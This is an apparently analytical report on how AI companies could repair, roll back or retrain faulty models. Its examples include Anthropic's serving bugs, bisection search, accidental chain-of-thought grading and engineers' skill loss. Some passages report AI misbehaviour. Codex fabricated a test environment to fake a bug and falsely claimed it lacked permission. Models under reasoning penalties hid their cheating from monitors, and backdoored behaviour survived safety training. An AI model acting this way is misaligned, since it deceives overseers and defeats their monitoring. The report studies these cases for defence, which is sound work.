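Studies of old research code give some idea of how often archived programs fail. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, tested more than 9,000 files written in R, a language for statistics. The files came from more than 2,000 collections that researchers had put in a public archive so that others could repeat their work. On the first attempt, 74% of the files stopped with an error. After a program corrected common problems, such as references to folders that existed only on the author's computer, 56% still failed.

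People who know the code can do better. The Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge invited scientists to rerun their own programs from papers at least ten years old. Perkel reported that 35 participants had proposed 43 papers, 28 of which had led to published reports (*Challenge to scientists: does your ten-year-old code still run?*, *Nature*, 2020). The participants volunteered and chose their own papers, so the result is weak evidence about typical old code. But it suggests that a determined author can often revive a program that would fail an automatic test.

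Both projects dealt mostly with small scientific programs. Training code for a large model depends on more components, and companies replace those components faster. But an AI company has professional engineers, and the code it needs to revive is perhaps two years old. An archived pipeline may not run at the first attempt, but engineers may still be able to repair it.

### Text from before the suspect model

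Even if the code runs, the company still has to choose the training data. Collecting fresh text from the web would be a mistake if the suspect model had been writing there for a year, because its output would be mixed with everyone else's, mostly without labels, and a new model would learn from it. Filtering out suspicious text might miss traits that the data doesn't openly express.

An archive from before the suspect model existed avoids this problem. The safest archives date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when AI-written text was still uncommon online. Nobody can go back and collect more of this material, and adding new pages to such an archive without recording their dates spoils it for this purpose.

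The archive doesn't always have to be that old. If a company distrusts a model it first ran in January 2026, text from 2024 can't contain that model's output. Marin believes that its 32-billion-parameter base model was trained on no data from after July 2024, so that data would be free of the 2026 model's output, though it includes output from earlier models. If the company suspected that a fault had passed through several generations of models, it would need older data.

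A team that wanted only human-written text couldn't select data by date alone, because developers also add AI-written text on purpose. Two categories labelled as synthetic made up about 30% of the mixture that Marin used for most of the training run. The team could leave them out, but it would then have to find replacements or train on less data.

Later training depends even more on other models. Ai2 trained Olmo 3's reasoning models partly on synthetic examples of long reasoning, and used an earlier Olmo model to write exercises on long documents. Ai2 also tried applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without a separate stage of training on worked examples first. This removes one source of AI-written material, but the base model's mid-training had already included some reasoning examples.

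Lin and colleagues trained a model on public text and a public set of search questions, without synthetic data or a teacher model, but it was only a small model that ranks search results. They traced the origins of their data only as far as well-known public collections, which is reasonable for research. A team retraining after a compromise would have to trace each collection further, at least until it was sure that the suspect model had not helped choose or clean the text.

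A model trained only on old text would know nothing about recent events or software. The company could let it search for newer information, or add recent sources that people had checked.

### What a new run would cost

A common approximation for the arithmetic in training is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

We assume that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. The speed is realistic for Nvidia's H100 chip. Ai2 trained its 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960 tokens a second per chip, which works out to 6 × 32 billion × 1,960 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second under the formula.

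A small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

Dividing by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 210 million chip-seconds, or about 58,000 chip-hours, which cost $146,000. On 1,024 chips, the run would take less than two and a half days. A university department could pay for this, and so could many small companies.

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, used here to represent a very large commercial model, is about 6,000 times bigger. On 100,000 chips it takes

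5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds,

or about 145 days. That is 347 million chip-hours, which cost about $870 million.

These estimates are optimistic because they assume that nothing goes wrong. The formula gives about 730,000 chip-hours for the main pretraining run of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model. The actual run took 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. That adds up to about 977,000 chip-hours, a third more than the formula gives. With the same overhead, the very large run would take about 190 days and cost nearly $1.2 billion, not counting later training and testing.

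Good records save money mostly by letting a team skip experiments. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* notes that the research before a final run can use ten times as many resources as the run itself. If that held for the very large model, repeating the research would cost another $8.7 billion. A team that knew which settings had worked could skip most of it, but probably not all, because new data or chips would require some new trials.

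Before starting a long run, the team can also find mistakes with little compute by training a few small models and checking that they behave as the old records predicted. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released five small models trained with the same recipe, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that a trend line through the four smaller models' average test scores predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. Small models won't reveal every problem, as Marin found when its run became unstable at a larger size.

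A leading company already has the chips, so the time matters more to it than the cost. Retraining would occupy 100,000 of its chips for five or six months while competitors advanced. The company might prefer to train a smaller model first. A run a tenth as large would take about two weeks on the same chips and cost $87 million, and the smaller model could do useful work while the company decided whether it needed the full-sized one.

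### What outsiders can already train

If a company lost its records or staff, people elsewhere might still know how to train a model. Many organisations publish weights, but far fewer publish enough to train the model again. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as Olmo and Marin. Most of the best-known downloadable models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, come without their full training data. Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models.

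One person could manage the smallest fully open projects. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote nanochat, a program that covers every step from raw text to a working chatbot. According to Willison's *nanochat*, it has about 8,000 lines of code, so a competent programmer could read all of it. Training GPT-2 took OpenAI about a week and cost about $43,000 in 2019. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported in January 2026 that nanochat beat GPT-2's score in about three hours for $73. Less than a week later, nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* recorded a time of 2.76 hours. Some work of this kind has involved AI help. METR (2026) reports that AI agents received credit for four recent entries in a similar public contest.

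An individual can therefore recreate GPT-2, a leading model from 2019. It has little practical use today, but nanochat is good evidence that the basic method is short, public and easy to teach.

Larger open projects have produced much better models. The table applies the formula above to the published sizes of these models, including those from the Swiss project Apertus, and compares the results with the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. For Marin's new model, which was still in training in October 2026, the calculation counts only the 23 billion parameters used for each token, out of 535 billion in total.

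| Model | Training tokens | Operations | Cost under the assumptions above | The very large run is bigger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 2.7B | 5.3 trillion | 8.5 × 10²² | $150,000 | 5,900 times |
| Olmo 3 32B (main pretraining) | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million | 470 times |
| Marin's new model | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.3 million | 200 times |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $11 million | 80 times |

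Models trained with more computing aren't always more capable. Apertus used about six times as much computing as Olmo 3, but in Ai2's mathematics tests its base model scored 39.7 and Olmo 3's scored 61.9. The comparison may favour Olmo 3, because Ai2 designed the test suite and the tests are mostly in English, while Apertus covers many languages. Even so, the gap suggests that the choice of data and later stages of training can matter more than a sixfold difference in computing. A recovery team with few chips might therefore do better than one with many if its records are better.

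It is hard to say how many months the fully open models are behind. According to *Open source*, on the news site AIAIAI.FYI, a Hugging Face report from autumn 2026 put open models two to five months behind the best closed ones, but that figure covers open models in general, not just those that outsiders could retrain. In late 2025, Ai2's best model roughly matched Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba had released that April. It scored higher on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9) and lower on GPQA (57.5 against 67.3). It was therefore about half a year behind another fairly small model. Wolfe acknowledges in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that it was further behind the strongest models, but stresses that outsiders could retrain Olmo 3 from scratch. Ai2's newest release, Olmicro, is much smaller and isn't meant to close the gap.

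People who have the files for Olmo 3 may still lack the means to use them. Lin and colleagues think retraining the larger Olmo models is beyond most individual research groups, because Ai2 needed 1,024 chips for 56 days. In an emergency, a government or a large company could easily pay the $2.75 million that Ai2 estimates for this. The recipes also seem to work for other groups. Donaghy and colleagues adapted one from Ai2 for OPEN-1B, and Marin copied the dimensions of an earlier Olmo model.

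These projects also don't all depend on the same hardware. Marin 32B was trained on Google's chips, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model with 16 billion parameters that its developers trained entirely on AMD's. If one supplier's chips or software became suspect, some people would already have working code for another's.

A project of this size may need only a few people to run it. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days one person kept that run going, though that engineer could draw on colleagues, earlier runs and outside advice. Newcomers can also learn part of the job. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a course for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model, covers failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts, but it can't replace the experience of rescuing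 a failing run.

The small number of experts also makes this capacity fragile. At least ten former Ai2 staff, including the core of the Olmo team, have joined Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. When Ai2's chief executive left in March 2026, its board chair said that extreme-scale work was very hard to do inside a nonprofit. Ai2 still has a $152 million programme with the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, and its new computing cluster is running. Iz Beltagy, an original Olmo team member who has returned to lead its research, says in Ai2's *OMAI compute now live* that the plans include larger pretraining runs.

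The open projects share data and advice, so they are less independent than one might expect from their number. The test answers that spoiled Marin's first attempt at its final stage came from a data collection put together by Ai2. When the run was unstable, one of the remedies Marin tried came from Luca Soldaini, then at Ai2 and now at Microsoft. This sharing makes each project stronger, but a hidden fault in a popular data set could affect several of them at once.

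## Finding and repairing a fault without starting over

Retraining a very large model takes months and costs around a billion dollars, even though most of what it replaces may have been working. In a repair, staff correct only the fault and keep the rest. They usually have to:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. reproduce the fault, which means making it happen on demand;
3. locate the change or component that causes it;
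4. correct it;
5. confirm that the fault has gone and that the correction hasn't broken anything else.

Preserved material helps staff most in locating a fault, because they can compare a version that works with one that doesn't. Noticing a fault depends more on people, such as the testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. If staff can't reproduce the fault, they can still try to correct it, but they won't know whether the correction worked or the fault only stopped appearing for a while.

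### Three overlapping faults in Claude

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is Anthropic's account of three separate faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. All three were in the systems that served the models, so nobody had to change the weights.

| Fault | Introduced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 | September 4 |
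| A wrong setting on some servers made very unlikely tokens look likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers | August 25 | September 2 |
| A compiler bug made the serving software sometimes discard the likeliest next token | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing error lasted longest. For more than three weeks it affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests over its servers, and by August 31 the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff had no clear way to match user reports with recent changes and didn't immediately connect the complaints to the server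 change.

A test could easily miss the error at first. Suppose, for illustration, that Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points, which is less than the chance variation on most tests. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, which staff would probably notice if they were testing the live service. Anthropic did not run its regular tests continuously on the live service at the time, but it has since started to.

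Other things also hid the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final answer may miss it. Engineers had few bad answers to study because privacy rules limited their access to users' conversations. The three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports seemed contradictory. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

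### Tracing the compiler bug

The compiler bug needed the most specialised knowledge. To choose the next token, the serving software calculates a probability for each candidate and keeps only the most likely ones. Anthropic's models computed these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but Google's chips work natively with 32 bits, and the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two steps in the program could therefore round the same numbers differently. As a simplified example, 0.4004 and 0.4001 are equal to three decimal places but not to four. When the two steps ranked different tokens as most likely, the software sometimes dropped the most likely token from the candidates.

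In December 2024, engineers added a workaround after seeing tokens occasionally dropped. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results.

The bug was also very hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. To find the cause, engineers had to understand the chips' number formats, the compiler's conversions and the purpose of an old workaround. Good records would show when somebody added and removed the workaround, but an engineer would still need a reason to suspect it. Experiments on developers' debugging skill give some evidence on whether people keep this kind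 of knowledge once agents do the daily work.

Anthropic corrected the fault by switching to an exact method and using 32 bits for more of the calculation, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although staff could not reproduce the bug there. That was sensible because rolling back took little effort, but staff could not confirm that they had fixed anything on that model.

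Despite better tests, something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more faults, in March and April 2026. Only the first two overlapped, but together the three again looked like a general decline. In the hardest case, engineers meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as the tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug difficult to reproduce inside the company, and staff took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause.

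Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to two of its models to review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. AI help can therefore be valuable in a repair, and a company that has to fall back on an older model may lose some of that help. But staff already knew which changes were at fault by then, so the test did not show whether either model could have picked them out from thousands of others.

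### Search by halving

Programmers can often locate a faulty change without understanding it. Suppose a team has made 4,096 changes since the last version known to work. The team tests the version halfway through. If that version has the fault, the faulty change is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. Repeating this halves the remaining changes each time, so 12 tests leave only one (2¹² = 4,096). Testing the versions one after another would take about 2,000 tests on average.

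Ordinary software can run this search, so a team can use it without AI. The search also remains practical when agents produce large amounts of code, since doubling the number of changes adds only one test. Someone must still understand the faulty change well enough to correct it, which may be difficult if an agent wrote it and nobody read it.

The method needs a reliable test, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 95% of the time, the chance that all 12 are right is only 54% (0.95¹²). For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, a team would have to send about 570 requests to each version it tests for a 99% chance of triggering the fault at least once, and would then have to recognise the bad answer.

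Overlapping faults also complicate the search, because a version may fail the test for a different reason from the one the team is looking for. And the search finds the change that made a fault appear, which may not be the change that contains it. In Anthropic's case, it would probably have led engineers to the rewrite that removed the workaround, which would have been a very useful clue, but the bug itself was elsewhere.

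A team that lets an agent run the search also has to check the agent's evidence. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex, running a version of GPT-5, to find the change that had broken part of a user interface. The code had no tests, so the usual automatic search wouldn't work. Codex first named a change made after the period being searched, which was impossible, and then one or two others that were obviously wrong. Its next suggestion looked plausible, and Codex reported confirming it with a test.

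Luu asked for a video of the real application before and after the change. Codex falsely said it lacked permission and offered a video from a simpler test setup. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. But something felt wrong, so Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the failure. The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu still thinks it saved a great deal of time.

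This is one engineer's experience with a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so it can't show how often agents do this. Still, a person caught the fabrication by reproducing the bug, which took much less work than the search. A recovery team that has to delegate most of the work should probably still have a person do that step.

### When each test is a training run

If the fault came from training, staff can first test the saved checkpoints, as they would when choosing a restore point. This takes little compute because the models already exist. The tests may show which two checkpoints the fault appeared between, but not which of the many changes made to data, graders and settings in that period caused it. To find the cause, the team may have to train a model for each test.

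If a small training run takes two days and costs $50,000, twelve tests in a row take 24 days and cost $600,000. A team with enough chips can save time by training several models at once. With three runs at a time, for example, it can divide the changes into four groups instead of two, so each round leaves only a quarter of them to search.

| Runs at once | Rounds | Total runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
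| 1 | 12 | 12 | 24 days | $600,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 12 days | $900,000 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 | 8 days | $1.4 million |
| 15 | 3 | 45 | 6 days | $2.25 million |

All of these cost far less than retraining a large commercial model. However, two runs with the same settings can behave differently by chance, so the team might need several runs per test, and three runs would triple the cost.

The search fails if the fault appears only at full scale, as Marin's instability did, because every small model will look sound. Searching with full-sized runs would take too long, since 12 in a row at 145 days each would last almost five years. If the fault appeared late in training, the team could start each test from a checkpoint saved shortly before it and repeat only the last part. Otherwise engineers have to work out the likely cause from logs, theory and experience, and test only one or two ideas.

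### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Some training faults hide the evidence that people would use to find them. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. Developers try not to grade this reasoning during training, because a model that loses points for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it.

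During a training run at Google, a model's cheating seems to have become harder to detect from its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) says that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the model's solutions during the run, while words about cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of the model's cheating that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

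The run was small and not part of any production model. When Google did a similar run with the reasoning removed from view, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty had caused the drop. Google could correct this fault in the training pipeline without having to fix any finished weights.

At OpenAI, the same kind of fault reached models the company had already released. In May 2026, its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported that graders had seen the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered this with a new automated system that scanned its past training runs. It found no clear damage but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

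As a check, OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, one of the affected models, and found no difference in a score for how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, but points out that a model might have stopped mentioning a rare, worrying goal without changing the overall score. Redwood adds that later models may inherit such faults.

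A person with some training records could have found a similar fault at Anthropic in an afternoon. Graders saw the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the error also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that reading 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have revealed it. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random samples all miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it.

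Redwood also suggests a test that scales better. Staff change only the reasoning in a saved episode and check whether the grade changes by more than it would by chance. If it does, the grader is using the reasoning. Staff can run this test without AI help and without understanding the model's weights.

### Correcting a model by training it further

The obvious way to repair a fault in a model's weights is more training. Staff collect examples of the bad behaviour and reward better answers until the fault stops appearing. This often works when the behaviour is common and easy to recognise. But if the behaviour appears only after a rare trigger, and none of the examples contains that trigger, the model won't show the behaviour during training and the training can't correct it.

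In January 2024 researchers reported that some behaviour deliberately trained into a model can survive later safety training. Gong and colleagues describe newer defences but say it remains unclear whether these still protect a model after many further updates. Accidental faults may be easier to remove than planted ones, but a company that suspects sabotage shouldn't count on an easier repair.

More training can also teach a model to hide the fault. Zvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's 2025 finding that training a model's reasoning to meet particular criteria may improve performance for a while, but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can make the model conceal its intentions. If staff grade a repair with the monitor they used in training, a model that still has the fault may therefore get a perfect result. They need tests that weren't used in training, preferably including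 some that check what the model did as well as what it wrote.

The repair may damage something else. Gong and colleagues note that further training can make a model more capable but worse at refusing harmful requests or protecting privacy. So staff have to repeat the old safety tests along with the new one.

### Choosing between repair, rollback and retraining

The decision depends partly on cost. Let R be the cost of attempting a repair, s the chance that it works and staff can confirm this, and L the cost of a rollback. If the team tries a repair first and rolls back only if that fails, the expected cost is R + (1 − s) × L. Rolling back immediately costs L. So an attempt at repair is worthwhile if

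R < s × L

If the $600,000 search has a 50% chance of leading to a confirmed repair, it is worthwhile when a rollback would cost more than $1.2 million. Losing a year's progress would certainly cost a leading company more than that. But this calculation assumes that the fault does no harm while staff work on it, so they should restrict or stop a dangerous model first. By the same calculation, repair is much less worthwhile when sabotage is likely, because staff will rarely be able to confirm that they have removed a fault somebody hid.

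A reasonable rule would be:

- If the fault is recent and the previous version is sound, roll back first and look for the cause afterwards.
- If the fault is in code or settings, repair it in place once there is a test that fails before the correction and passes after it.
- If the fault is in the weights, use further training only when the behaviour is easy to trigger, nobody is likely to have hidden it, and independent tests can confirm the result. Otherwise return to a checkpoint from before the fault.
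- Retrain only if no sound checkpoint is good enough for the work, and only after removing the cause from the data and the pipeline.

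## Whether people keep the skills to do the work unaided

Every recovery task includes steps that saved files can't do for anyone, such as recognising a misleading test or judging why a training run is failing. Three different losses could leave a company without people who can do them:

- Practised engineers forget how to do work they have handed to AI.
- Newcomers never learn it, because AI was already doing it when they arrived.
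- Nobody understands a particular system, because AI built most of it.

A company could lose the ability to do this work unaided if its engineers forget their skills, if newcomers never learn them, or if nobody understands the current system. These problems can occur separately. An engineer with twenty years of experience may keep every general skill and still not understand code that agents wrote last month. A company may keep its veterans in practice for a decade while training nobody to replace them. Practice helps prevent forgetting, but newcomers need training, and even an expert needs time to study an unfamiliar system. Nobody has published a test of these abilities at a leading AI company, so the evidence comes from other professions and from short experiments with programmers.

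### Practised people who forget

Some of the most direct evidence on forgetting comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

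The researchers did not assign procedures at random, so the fall of six percentage points in three months may be due to different patients in the second period or to the season. A fall that large would be alarming if it reflected a loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no loss of unaided skill among doctors in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. Three of the six got worse and three got better. The margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss.

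Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The skill may therefore dip while people rely on AI and return once they work without it. That would be reassuring for a company with months to recover, but one that had to switch off its AI suddenly would be closer to the Polish case.

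The comparison with doctors probably understates how much skill engineers could lose. All these doctors still guided the camera and looked at the screen themselves, while an engineer who delegates a whole task to an agent may not practise any part of it.

Airline pilots are a better comparison in this respect, because the autopilot flies most of the route. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds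 wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

The study was small and did not follow the same pilots over time, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. But the pattern is worrying for recovery, because diagnosing a failing training run is more like recognising a failed instrument than holding an aircraft level. Engineers who return to writing code by hand may find they still can, and assume too quickly that their other skills are intact. The link with mind-wandering also suggests that engineers might keep more skill by supervising an agent closely than by approving its work at the end.

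Programmers seem to practise some diagnostic habits less when they use AI. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents reported that with AI they less often step through code one instruction at a time with a debugger, read less documentation, and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. They may be fixing as many bugs while getting less of the practice they would need without AI, although a survey of people's impressions can't establish that.

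### Newcomers who never learn

Learning to program involves making mistakes and working out what went wrong, and AI can remove much of that. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

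According to InfoQ (2026), programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a single session. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill most needed for repair. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average.

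Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants had AI write everything and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code and averaged 24%. Seven asked only conceptual questions, solved their own errors, and averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. These groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

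The experiment measured what people learned about one library, Trio, in about an hour, not what they know after a year in a job. The participants had no reason to expect they would need Trio again. They used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, and Shen and Tamkin expect that agents, which require even less work from the user, would reduce learning further. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the result applies to experienced people learning something new as well as to beginners. Experienced people at AI companies often have to learn something new because the tools change every few months.

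Other studies have found that AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic. In the March version of the paper, access raised test scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the advantage remained a week later, partly because students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information.

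Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it. But their study was retrospective and compared only six doctors.

These findings are reasonably consistent with the idea that AI helps people learn when it gives them more time to work on the hard part of a task, and harms learning when it does the hard part for them. An AI company could help newcomers learn by having them do the hard parts themselves, but it has little commercial reason to, since a newcomer who delegates everything will usually look just as productive.

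### Systems that nobody built by hand

Engineers have always had to work on code that somebody else wrote, but they could usually ask the person who wrote it, or at least assume that the code had once made sense to somebody. If agents wrote the code and people approved it without reading it, there may be nobody who ever understood it.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured how well people understand code they produced with an agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code.

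The students with the agent finished faster and produced better programs, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on understanding them. Among the students with the agent, those who already knew more about web development understood their code better, but novices' programs were just as accurate, so a manager could not have told from the finished programs alone who understood them.

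In the last part of the study, the students had to add features to their programs without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version. The adjusted result is weaker evidence than the comparison of understanding, because the agent had affected the quality of the first version. The unadjusted result is mildly encouraging for recovery, since people can sometimes extend good code that they don't fully understand. But adding a button to a small game is much easier than finding hidden sabotage in a training pipeline.

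The study tested students on one small project. Some of the questions tested their memory of their code, which an engineer in a real emergency could look up.

Larger systems raise a different problem, because someone has to know how the parts fit together and why people designed them that way. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) uses its title as a term for the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. It retells software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team that, by the seventh week of its project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. Nobody on the team could explain why they had made particular design decisions, though the code was not especially messy. This is one anecdote about students, but they could not have forgotten how to program in seven weeks, so it suggests that people who can still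 program may be unable to maintain a system they don't understand.

### What code review shows

Code review is one of the main ways people come to understand code they didn't write. Before a change enters a shared project, someone other than its author usually reads it and comments on particular lines. Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes.

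| Measure | Change from early 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Code submitted by the median regular contributor | Up 183% |
| Human comments per thousand lines, changes with detected AI use | Down to 36% of the early-2024 rate |
| Human comments per thousand lines, other changes | Down to 46% of the early-2024 rate |
| Share of changes without detected AI use that a person reviewed | Steady at about 80% |

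People still reviewed most changes but wrote much less about each line. The share reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. By the end of the period, people reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from the 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of them, down from about half in early 2024.

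The reviewers may not have been doing any less work. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line gets 46% as many comments, the total number of comments is

2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

times what it was. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines a median for regular contributors with an average over all reviewed changes. But it suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or more, and spreading them over far more code.

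These figures measure attention. A reviewer who could explain every line of a change may not comment on it, especially if AI has already corrected the obvious mistakes. Another may leave ten comments about variable names and miss a serious flaw. People may also discuss a change in a meeting or a private chat, which the analysis can't count. Bodkin and colleagues warn that people may understand the work well even if the rate falls, or poorly even if it holds steady. They therefore propose comprehension audits, in which people have to explain their work to an auditor without AI.

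The comparison between the two kinds of change is also imprecise, because the "other" changes must include some that AI helped to write. Only 17% of changes carried a visible sign of AI use by the end, and programmers don't always leave one. And public projects may differ from the private code at leading companies, where agents do more of the work.

Still, if people read code less carefully now, fewer of them may know it when it fails, even if all of them could have understood it with more time.

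### Fogbank

A lost skill matters less if people can regain it. In the 2000s the United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, reports that the government closed the Fogbank factory after finishing the last W76 warhead in 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to make Fogbank again to extend the life of the warheads, the factory was gone, most of the people who had run the process were no longer available, and the documents were incomplete. A Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, quoted by Fox News, found that the agency responsible for the warheads "had kept few records of the process" in the 1980s.

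The new staff reconstructed the process from those records and built a factory that met modern safety rules. Their product was purer than the original but didn't work as intended. They later discovered that an impurity in the old Fogbank was essential, and changed the process to put it back. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site and therefore a weaker source, a newer cleaning step had removed the impurity, and the original makers had apparently not known that it mattered. If so, even complete records of what they knew would not have included this.

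The agency certified the process again in 2008, eight years after deciding to restart production. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) puts the cost of dealing with the production problems at $69 million. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was a year late.

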